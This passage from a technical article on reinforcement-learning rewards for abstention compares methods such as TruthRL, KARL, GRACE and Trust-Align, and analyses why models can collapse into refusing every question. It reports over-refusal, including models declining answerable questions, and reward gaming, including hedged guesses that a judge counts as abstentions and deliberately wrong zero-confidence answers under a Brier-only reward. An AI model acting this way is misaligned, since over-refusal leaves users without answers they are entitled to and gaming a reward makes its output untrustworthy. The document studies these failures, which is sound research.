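With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL gave about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of correct answers was four points higher. At the higher thresholds, the advantage nearly disappeared. If an abstention is worth 0.4, the fixed reward of 0.4 scored 60.4 and AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 scored 60.6.

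The abstentions look sound. Compared with the fixed reward of 0, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 led the model to withhold additional answers, about 13% of which would have been right. Raising γ to 1 led it to withhold still more, about 37% of which would have been right. Both figures lie between the break-even points of the runs being compared, so in this experiment the model did roughly what Chow's rule recommends.

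The difference was larger when the model began training without having imitated any searches. With a fixed abstention reward of only 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of questions, while with AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 it abstained on 24.6% and got 45.9% right. Answering would have been the better choice wherever the model had more than a 5% chance of success, so the size of the abstention reward can't explain this collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) attributes such failures to the training process. The batch adjustment probably prevented the collapse in AWA-RL, although the experiments don't test it separately from the per-question reward.

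### KARL and the choice of metric

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without retrieval on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries. KARL has two stages. The first uses a binary reward on half the questions, which gives nothing for abstaining, to encourage the model to try to answer. The second uses the KARL reward on every question. The results on NaturalQuestions were as follows.

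| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstains | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL raised accuracy over the untrained model and cut errors, while the ternary reward cut errors further but lowered accuracy. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score, (1 − U)(1 − F) + U·T, where T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. This simplifies to T + U(1 − U) because the three shares add up to 1. An abstention is therefore worth less the more often the model abstains. Once the model abstains more than half the time, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention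 lowers the score, which is strange for a measure of reliability. This is why Qwen's ternary version scores only 26.0, against 51.3 for KARL.

When abstentions have a fixed value, which reward does better depends on that value. Across both models and four test sets, KARL beats the ternary reward in seven of eight comparisons if an abstention is worth 0, and in two of eight if it is worth 0.5. KARL mostly suits users who want more answers. But the ternary reward is designed for abstentions worth 0, so KARL's lead at that value suggests that it also does something better than the ternary reward.

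The first stage is probably responsible, rather than the adaptive reward. When Gao and colleagues used the KARL reward alone from the start, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly and 14.0% wrongly, and abstained on 50.0%, which is close to the plain ternary result. When the first stage used only the binary reward, abstention disappeared and did not return. A mixture preserved enough abstentions to build on while the model learned to answer better.

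The choice of training questions mattered at least as much. When KARL's Llama model was trained on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it had too few failures to learn to recognize them. It then abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

Gao and colleagues also ran into the problem of hedged guesses discussed earlier. When a judge model sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, training produced ambiguous responses that the judge could count as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The team therefore searches for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sends only the remaining responses to the judge. This method still lets some guesses count as abstentions. When asked what would follow if farmers killed the local hawks, the ternary model predicted more chickens but added that it didn't know the exact outcome,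 so the response counted as an abstention and the prediction wasn't penalized.

### Does a model need to learn when to abstain?

An alternative is to have the model answer every question, then withhold the answers whose score on a separate confidence measure falls below a cut-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL with this approach on three models and three sets of factual questions. They set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same share of questions, which removes any advantage from abstaining more.

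A simple score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words was much worse than TruthRL for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. The starting model had been wrong on 59% of the questions left unanswered using this score, compared with 84% for TruthRL. The figure was 85% with a score based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers differed. TruthRL's remaining lead came from better answers, which fits its results on comparison questions.

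The team then trained models with a binary reward for correctness and added a confidence estimator that uses the model's internal activations. At equal coverage, the error rate among answers was 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. This improvement is small, but the practical advantage is larger, since a developer can change the confidence cut-off at any time, while a new abstention reward requires a new training run and may not change the abstention rate much.

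### Short answers, mostly small models

The most consistent finding is a fall in wrong answers, by more than half in TruthRL's experiments, the rerun by Gao and colleagues, and Jha and colleagues' larger model. The effect on accuracy varies much more. Without retrieval, Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions barely changed in TruthRL's experiments (43.9% to 43.8%) but fell by four points in the rerun, which trained on different questions and didn't let the model reason before answering.

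Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues also trained larger ones, and the benefit was smaller for models that were better before training. On CRAG with retrieval, the ternary reward raised the truthfulness score by 25.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama but by 8.5 points for one with 70 billion. For the larger model, wrong answers fell from 26.4% to 17.3% and accuracy hardly changed.

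These experiments also reward answers for being true, whether or not the passages support them. TruthRL's prompt lets the model answer from the references or from its own knowledge, so a correct answer that no passage supports gets the full reward. A faithfulness reward would need a different test of correctness, and perhaps a different reward for abstaining when the passages lack the answer.

Partial answers get no credit. If the reference answer is a list, TruthRL's judge accepts only a response with exactly the same items. Someone who asks for the five Great Lakes would learn a good deal from a response that names four, but that response earns −1, while "I don't know" earns 0. Gao and colleagues accept that rewards with only three outcomes are poorly suited to long answers. Pan and colleagues note that instead of abstaining, a real assistant might give a partial answer or ask a clarifying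 question, both of which the ternary reward discourages.

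## Why can a sound penalty train a model to refuse everything?

When abstaining earned 0.3 points, Jha and colleagues' Granite model stopped answering altogether. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. An error penalty that would make a rational agent abstain only on some questions can make a model that learns by trial and error abstain on every question.

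### How refusal becomes hard to unlearn

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5 and an abstention earns nothing, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above about 0.82. Four fifths of its training questions are hard, and it has a 25% chance of getting each one right. The rest are easy, with a 95% chance each. The model should abstain on the hard questions and answer the easy ones, which would earn an average of 0.145 points per question over the whole set.

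At first the model answers almost everything and loses about two points per question. It can stop these losses quickly by answering all questions less often, but learning to tell easy questions from hard ones takes longer. The answer rate can therefore fall close to zero before the model learns the difference.

By then, the two forces that should correct the mistake have weakened. The reward for a correct answer can encourage answering only when the model samples one, which almost never happens if it attempts an easy question once in 10,000 tries. The KL penalty should pull the model back towards answering, but it depends on the difference between the model's current probabilities and its starting ones. Going from one attempt in 10,000 to two barely changes that difference, so it barely lowers the penalty.

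### One factor in both forces

Let v be the model's score for answering, which sets its probability of answering at p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If its answer has probability q of being right, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) points on average. The expected score is p·m, and training moves v in proportion to the slope of that score:

p(1 − p) · m

The KL penalty adds a pull towards the starting score v₀:

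−p(1 − p) · β(v − v₀)

Both expressions contain p(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as the model stops answering. In the example, m averages −2.36 over all questions. The table shows the two forces when every question has the same v, the model initially answers 88% of the time, and β is 0.04.

| Answer probability | Push towards abstaining | KL pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.020 |
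| 1% | 0.023 | 0.0026 |
| 0.01% | 0.00024 | 0.000045 |

The pull never catches up at any realistic answer rate. The forces balance only when the model answers about twice in 10²⁵ attempts.

The KL penalty is also too small to keep the model from abstaining on everything. Doing so incurs a fixed penalty of β·ln(1/0.12), or 0.085 points, while answering 88% of the questions loses 2.07 points. Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the model stopped doing something it used to do often. By Che and colleagues' formula, that version would keep the answer rate at about 1.5% in this example. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its responses, would not help, because it fades in the same way as the ordinary KL penalty.

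### Three conditions

The collapse that Che and colleagues analyze needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the answer threshold.
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared, bounded readout, meaning a common signal with a limited range.
- Abstention is an action that the model chooses during training.

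In the analysis, the score for answering is an offset shared by all questions plus a weight times a confidence signal between 0 and 1. Losses on hard questions lower the shared offset, which lowers the score for answering easy questions too. To recover, the model has to give the confidence signal enough weight to separate easy questions from hard ones, but that weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. If each question had its own score, training would follow Chow's rule except on questions very close to the threshold.

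Real models may well use a shared signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a single confidence measure predicted GPT-4o's abstentions better than the alternatives, and the model was more likely than not to abstain when that measure fell below about 77%. But the study tested a model that was already trained, so it doesn't show that training on hard questions would change a model's behavior on easy ones.

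The collapse is also easy to miss, because the mean reward climbs from −2.07 towards 0, which looks like steady learning. When p is small, it is almost equal to e^v, and v falls at a rate of about |m|p, so 1/p grows at the constant rate |m|. After t units of training, p is about 1/(|m|t) and the mean reward is about −1/t. A model that always abstains also scores 0, so a developer needs to track coverage separately, ideally on questions the model is known to be able to answer.

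### How GRPO changes the penalty

The calculations so far assume that training follows the average reward directly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the penalty the developer chose. In a group of eight with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8. The wrong answer's advantage is

(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

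whatever λ is. The penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Group of eight | Advantages, λ = 1 | Advantages, λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong, seven abstaining | Wrong: −2.65 | Wrong: −2.65 |
| One correct, seven abstaining | Correct: +2.65 | Correct: +2.65 |
| One correct, one wrong, six abstaining | Correct: +2.00, wrong: −2.00 | Correct: +0.92, wrong: −2.59 |

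Once the model rarely answers, nearly every group that contains an answer contains only one. A correct answer then gains as much as a wrong one loses, so GRPO encourages answering whenever q is above 0.5, instead of 0.82. On a question with a 70% chance of success, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the developer's reward, but GRPO now reinforces it.

While answers are still common, GRPO discourages answering such questions, as the developer intended. The two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so on questions between the two thresholds, the group size determines how often the model abstains. The collapse in the example still happens because the average chance of being right there is 39%, also below 50%, and GRPO therefore still lowers the shared score.

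Discarding groups that contain only abstentions doesn't help either. At an answer rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, and the model learns nothing from them. Some training methods discard these groups and sample replacements. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the reward's expected effect per sampled response unchanged, so each training step needs more samples and the model collapses after the same total number of samples. Dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold but doesn't stop the collapse.

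One experiment tested different penalties on a small component, with four adjustable numbers, that decided whether a frozen language model should answer. When the model answered much less than once per group, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all changed the component by the same amount.

The same cancellation may explain a puzzling result from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who trained TruthRL models with abstention rewards from −1 to 0. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 their coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further changed it little. A reward of −0.9 puts Chow's threshold at 0.05, so behavior should change only slightly. But in a group with one abstention and four wrong answers, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2 whether its reward is −0.9 or 0, and an advantage of zero at −1. This explanation is inferred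 from the formula, and the researchers did not test it.

### Silencing questions a model can answer

Che and colleagues also trained complete language models, starting with three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which ruled out GRPO's change to the penalty as the cause of any collapse. Four fifths of the training questions were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to begin with either a symbol for answering or one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering.

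The researchers then tested the model on 500 other questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random numbers. The median stayed at 1.000. So losses on the hard questions had made the model refuse the easy ones, which is strong evidence for the shared readout. At the end of the main runs, the push from the reward was exactly zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the pull from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

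A single run of the 7-billion-parameter version differed in two ways: the model was more cautious from the start, and it later partly recovered. Before training, when it had the option to refuse, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median answer probability still collapsed to around 0.0001 within ten steps, while the control's rose to 0.93. The median stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then began to recover and was back at 1.0 by the end. The mean was only 0.65, so many questions still had a low answer probability. The theory predicts a late recovery, but not whether it will arrive within a practical training budget. In one set of simulations, small changes in the penalty or in the quality of the confidence signal moved the recovery from tens of thousands of steps to more than ten million.

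### How often should one expect a collapse?

These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real model, but Che and colleagues built the training mix to meet their first condition. Both models belong to one family and answered short factual questions. The two-symbol choice also makes refusing unusually simple. A model that has to refuse in its own words, for example by writing "The sources do not say", may behave differently, but nobody has tested this.

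The first condition is easy to meet by accident, since a developer who wants to teach abstention will naturally pick difficult questions. When AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, appeared in 2025, at least 33 of the more than 36 models on its leaderboard gave more wrong answers than right ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, those 33 or more models would score worse on those questions by answering them all than by refusing them all.

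Yet TruthRL's models cut their errors without refusing everything. Che and colleagues offer two reasons. TruthRL's error penalty is 1, so its threshold is already 0.5 and GRPO's division doesn't change it. Its training questions may also have been easy enough that a model would gain points by answering all of them. The second reason looks doubtful for the Llama run without retrieval. The version trained with a binary reward answered every test question and got 57% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points under the ternary reward. The ternary version still answered 55% of the questions. Unless the training questions were much easier than the test, one of the other conditions must have failed.

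A separate experiment also produced heavy abstention, but not a total collapse. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with answer thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. The untrained model was right on 57% of the test questions it answered, so answering every question would have lost points at all of those thresholds. Four versions of the training reduced the share of questions it answered from 79% to between 28% and 46%. The trained models' average scores ranged from −0.027 to 0.009, about what a model would earn by never answering. Training lasted only 252 updates, but that was far longer than the ten steps in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had collapsed.

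The theory doesn't fit every collapse, either. The search agent that abstained on 99.9% of questions, described earlier, earned 0.05 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. The first condition would have held only if the agent answered correctly less than 5% of the time when training began.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues address the problem by removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report how confident it is. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and withholds the answers whose confidence falls below it.

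This needs a proper scoring rule, a reward under which the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The best known is the Brier score, (c − Y)², where c is the reported confidence, Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower is better. If the chance q that the answer is right is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. Training moves the report in proportion to 2(q − c). Because the model always answers, this push doesn't shrink as it would if the model rarely answered. Even a report stuck at 0 gets an upward push of 2q.

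A Brier score alone would be a bad reward, though. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a correct answer:

R = Y − (c − Y)²

If the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected value of this reward is q², where q is the probability that its answer is correct. An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always has a higher expected reward. The same approach provably works for other proper scoring rules if the score is bounded and the correctness reward is large enough. The logarithmic score, another common choice, is unbounded, so the proof does not cover it. The table shows the expected reward for a model that reports its confidence honestly.

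| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores better than any uncertain answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a model that way, it wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. The logarithmic version favors a deliberately wrong answer even over one with a 50% chance of being right. It caused a similar collapse in a toy guessing game but not on real questions, where it reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

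Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more than one point. With one point, the slope of q² is zero when q is zero, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets no gradient toward improving. They also warn against switching off the confidence score below the deployment threshold, even though the developer will withhold those answers anyway. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.750, switching it off let confidence settle at 0.7499 on answers that deserved less.

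The combined reward still contains Chow's rule. Suppose a user with threshold t values a correct answer at 1 − t, a wrong one at −t and an abstention at 0, and sees only answers with a confidence of at least t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the value of an answer with confidence c is c − c²/2 if it is correct and −c²/2 if it is wrong, which is exactly half of R in each case. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward this way, and *BAS* (2026) uses a similar average to evaluate the confidence that models report. The reward therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once instead of the single threshold set by a fixed penalty.

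### How well do confidence reports work?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of these passages from two thirds of the training examples, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares their reward with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Ranking is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

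| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Six other test sets: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model lost almost no accuracy by stating its confidence honestly. On new kinds of question, however, its stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, enough to make a threshold of 0.8 behave like one of 0.6. A ranking score of 0.69 is also modest. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's answers were ranked slightly better, at 0.72, by the probabilities it assigned to their words, although this method did worse on the other test sets.

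Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned 0.5 for abstaining, and its stated confidence was much less accurate. That comparison is weak evidence about abstention, because they told this model never to abstain during the test and had never asked it to state its confidence during training.

Che and colleagues tested their remedy on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse, with two points for a correct answer. They read the confidence from the model's internal activations instead of asking the model to state it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to around 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

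These runs show that the remedy avoids total refusal, but they are weak evidence that the models learned which answers to withhold. The Brier scores were 0.22 and 0.05. If they cover the same questions as the accuracy figures, a model that always reported its average accuracy as its confidence would have scored about as well. The simulations are more encouraging. With a good confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 47% of the questions, the model with a confidence report answered 44%, and the model with an abstention action answered none.

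### Choosing a threshold afterwards

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a method that trains for accuracy and estimates confidence separately. This method also leaves abstention until after training. At equal coverage, the accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 percentage points on average. But it often damaged the confidence signals from Llama's own outputs, so the method works best with an estimator fitted to the model's activations after training.

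TruthRL gives a developer much less control over coverage. With Qwen2.5-7B on Google queries, coverage was 52%, 51% and 47% when the abstention reward was −0.5, 0 and 0.5, although these rewards correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On PopQA, coverage rose slightly at the highest abstention reward. Adding a confidence cut-off to a model that has already learned to abstain doesn't restore full control, because the cut-off can only withhold more answers.

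Any such cut-off depends on the confidence estimate, which may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model to judge whether the model's answers were right, and calibrated it on 500 TriviaQA questions. Using this judge instead of the original model's own calibrated confidence raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On Google queries, with the judge and a threshold of 0.65, the model answered 15% of the questions and got 46% of those wrong, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining.

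Part of that failure came from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses from the two test sets, they found that the grader had marked 40 correct ones wrong. With those corrected, the average score on the Google queries was close to zero, so there was still no evidence that answering was worthwhile. A developer could probably fix the cut-off with a few hundred graded answers from the new source.

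## How should a reward treat questions the sources cannot answer?

A confidence cut-off withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. In a grounded task, whether the model should answer also depends on the passages, because the model can be confident in a correct answer that they don't contain.

### Four outcomes and their payoffs

The outcome depends on whether the passages contain the answer and whether the model answers or declines. Here is one way to score the four combinations.

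| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the answer | 1 if right, −1 if wrong | Needless refusal: 0 |
| Passages lack the answer | −1 | Correct refusal: 1 |

Suppose the passages lack the answer to 30% of questions, and the model gets 70% of the others right when it answers. Always refusing earns 0.30 per question. Always answering earns 0.28 on the answerable questions and loses 0.30 on the rest, for a total of −0.02. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart therefore does best by never answering, while one that tells them apart perfectly earns 0.58.

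Penalizing needless refusals makes refusing every question less rewarding. Always refusing scores higher than always answering when the share of unanswerable questions exceeds the value in the last column.

| Charge for a needless refusal | Always refusing | Always answering | Refusing wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 17% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 31% |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.02 | 41% |

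The training mix and the penalty therefore have to be chosen together. If half the training questions are unanswerable, always refusing scores higher than always answering at all three penalty levels, and the penalty would have to reach 1.6 points for the two to tie.

The mix matters even for a model that can partly tell the questions apart. Suppose a set of passages looks four times as typical of an answerable question as of an unanswerable one. A model trained on a half-and-half mix should put the chance that the question is answerable at 80%. If only 10% of its training questions were unanswerable, it should say 97%. With no charge for needless refusals, answering pays only above 83%, so the first model should decline and the second should answer, given the same passages. A developer who trains on more unanswerable questions than users will ask should expect too many refusals, unless a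 charge makes up for it. (A charge of 0.5 lowers the 83% to 69%.)

A large penalty for abstaining on answerable questions can encourage guessing. When the model can tell that the passages contain the answer, Chow's rule applies, with the penalty as a negative reward for abstaining. A penalty of 1 lowers the confidence threshold for answering to 0, so a model that can't work out a difficult passage maximizes its expected reward by guessing. It seems safer to keep the penalty moderate and adjust the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

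### The hallucination tax

Many training sets contain no unanswerable questions, so refusing never earns a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four models trained to solve competition mathematics problems. Refusal rates on unanswerable problems fell for every model. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set before training and 8% afterwards.

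To restore refusals, the team had OpenAI's o3-mini edit solvable problems until they could no longer be answered, usually by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers, beginning with 1, on a blackboard and erases one of them. The solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the words "beginning with 1", many answers fit. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

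The reward was 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or refusing an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else. When problems edited to be unsolvable replaced 10% of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 90% of such problems in a test set, compared with 2% under standard training. Its accuracy on grade-school problems was 85%, compared with 90% under standard training. The share of unsolvable problems needed in training varied by model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused almost nothing at 10% and needed about 30%. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B.

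Shi and colleagues also report that refusal spread to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of these questions. They take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored just as well. Reviewers also judged only 87% of a sample of 300 edited problems to be properly unanswerable, so some of the training probably rewarded refusals of problems that had an answer.

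Faithfulness rewards can cause the same erosion, as Pham and colleagues found with Authored-Sentence Credit.

### True answers that the passages do not support

The payoff table counts any answer to a question the sources cannot answer as an error, but some of those answers are true. If the question is about California and the passages are about Texas, a model may remember that California doesn't tax prizes from its own lottery.

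The case for rewarding correct answers that the passages alone don't support is that the reader still gets a correct answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models at the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Many of the questions they answered correctly were ones they got wrong without any passages, so an incomplete passage can evidently help. On this view, a model should answer whenever the passages and its memory together are enough.

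How much a strict rule would lose depends on the questions. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) counted the test questions that Llama-2-13B could reliably answer from memory when the retrieved passages didn't help. These questions made up 18% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA but only 3% of a set of Google queries.

One argument for penalizing such answers is that the reader can't check them. A faithfulness checker can't either, because it has only the passages. Rewarding correct answers from memory also weakens the incentive to read the passages. In the example above, suppose the model's memory is right on 40% of the unanswerable questions and those answers earn 1. Always answering then scores 0.22 instead of −0.02, even though the model still ignores whether the passages contain the answer.

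Sun and colleagues take a middle position. They train with DPO on pairs of responses, and prefer the true answer if the model reliably gives it without passages. If neither the model's memory nor the passages are reliable, they prefer "I don't know" even to the true answer, since rewarding a lucky guess would encourage more guessing. This distinguishes answers the model knows from lucky guesses, but readers still can't check an answer from memory against the passages.

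The remaining option is to leave the answer unscored, as Zhao and colleagues do in GRACE for any guess that follows a disclaimer. But every word of a response shares one advantage, so reinforcing the disclaimer also reinforces the guess, whether the guess is true or false.

Penalizing answers from memory seems right for a faithfulness reward, because the reward is meant to measure whether the sources support an answer. A developer who wants such answers could have the model put them in a separate, labelled field and score that field for truth.

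### Trust-Align and its score

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, adopt the strict rule. They count a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. Their method, Trust-Align, builds pairs of responses for DPO in four steps:

- They collect about 10,000 questions and find five documents for each that together support as much of the reference answer as possible.
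- They recombine documents so that the same question appears with different amounts of support. For unanswerable versions, they use documents on similar subjects that support none of the claims. This gives about 70,000 combinations.
- GPT-4 writes the preferred response from the supported claims only, and a program adds citations. If the documents support no claim, the preferred response is a refusal.
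- A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answers all the combinations and makes errors on about 40,000. The worst half of these, roughly 19,000, become the rejected responses.

The five kinds of errors are missing or wrong claims, answering when the model should refuse, refusing when it should answer, citing documents that don't support the statement, and citing redundant ones. The preferred responses omit whatever the documents don't support, so many are partial answers. The recipe doesn't add a note about what is missing.

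The team's metric, Trust-Score, averages three F1 scores. The refusal score averages how well the model identifies unanswerable questions and how well it identifies answerable ones. The content score measures how many of the supported reference claims the answers include. True claims from the model's memory get no credit in this score, because otherwise a model that didn't use the documents could outscore one that did. The third score measures the citations.

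When Llama-3-8B was trained without unanswerable questions, it answered every question on ASQA and had a Trust-Score of 59.0. When the training included unanswerable questions, it answered 56% and scored 69.2. The documents contained at least part of the answer to 64% of the questions, so the 56% response rate looks about right.

But refusing at a suitable rate doesn't mean refusing the right questions. The published refusal score and response rate imply that the model answered about 416 of ASQA's 610 answerable questions and declined about 219 of the 338 unanswerable ones, so nearly half its refusals were of answerable questions. On ELI5 it answered only about 73 of 207 answerable questions. Some of those refusals may be defensible, since one supported claim is enough to make a question "answerable", but a partial answer would usually have been better.

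Trust-Score also has a version of the 0/0 problem, because its citation part averages only over the questions a model answers. On ASQA, an untrained model that answered nothing scored 8.8, while another that answered about 14 of 948 questions scored 39.4, mostly because it cited sources well in those few answers.

### GRACE

Zhao and colleagues put more effort into making the unanswerable questions hard to spot. If answerable examples had only supporting passages and unanswerable ones had random passages, a model could learn to check whether the passages were on topic. They therefore run five retrieval methods of differing quality, including a random one, and keep five passages per question from each. They randomly split each method's results in half. In one half, they add any missing supporting passages in place of the lowest-ranked ones. In the other half, they replace any supporting passages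 with distracting ones. Each method has its own random split, so a question can be answerable in one example and unanswerable in another, and the model can't memorize which questions to decline.

The reward comes in stages:

- A response in the wrong format earns 0.
- A response in the right format that misjudges whether the evidence is sufficient earns 0.5.
- A response that correctly reports insufficient evidence earns 1.5.
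- A response that correctly treats the evidence as sufficient earns 1.5, plus credit for how closely its quoted evidence and its answer match the references.

Under GRACE, when half the questions are unanswerable, always refusing scores 1 on average and always answering scores 1 plus half the average content credit, so always refusing never scores higher. On an answerable question, even a wrong answer scores at least 1.5, while declining scores 0.5. GRACE therefore trains a model to judge whether the passages can answer the question, but gives it no incentive to decline when it is uncertain that it has read them correctly.

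The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy, according to a judge model, on questions about research papers (QASPER) and on HotpotQA. The ARENA method rewards answers and evidence but does not account for missing evidence. "Imitation" means copying correct responses built from GRACE's own data.

| Training | QASPER: answerable | QASPER: unanswerable | HotpotQA: answerable | HotpotQA: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
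| None | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Imitation | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

GRACE gives the best balance on both datasets. The comparison with Trust-Align is somewhat unfair, because GRACE trained on questions from these two datasets, while Trust-Align trained on other datasets that mostly call for long answers or lists. Still, Trust-Align's 11.5% on answerable HotpotQA questions is consistent with the needless refusals on ELI5.

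The results for Llama-3.1-8B are weaker. On HotpotQA, GRACE raised the model's accuracy on answerable questions from 27% to 89%, but its rate of correct refusals fell from 89% to 45%. Imitation did slightly better than GRACE on average. Each setting had only one run.

Tests support the more elaborate data construction. With the simple version (supporting passages alone or random distractors alone), the average of the two HotpotQA accuracies fell from 78.9% to 75.5%, and the match between quoted and reference evidence fell from 70 to 45. Without the half-and-half balancing, the model did slightly better with a retriever it had trained on and about three points worse with a new one.

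### Refusals that say what is missing

An answer of "The sources do not say" leaves the reader to work out what to look for next. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for explaining what is missing. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and the explanation earns a further 0.7 if a small verifier model finds that it matches a reference. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. About 30% of the questions in this training stage are unanswerable. In an earlier stage, the model learns to imitate 4,600 worked examples.

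The trained model was Qwen2.5-3B, and the test questions came from several fields. "Right reason" is the share of all unanswerable questions that the model declined with a correct explanation.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
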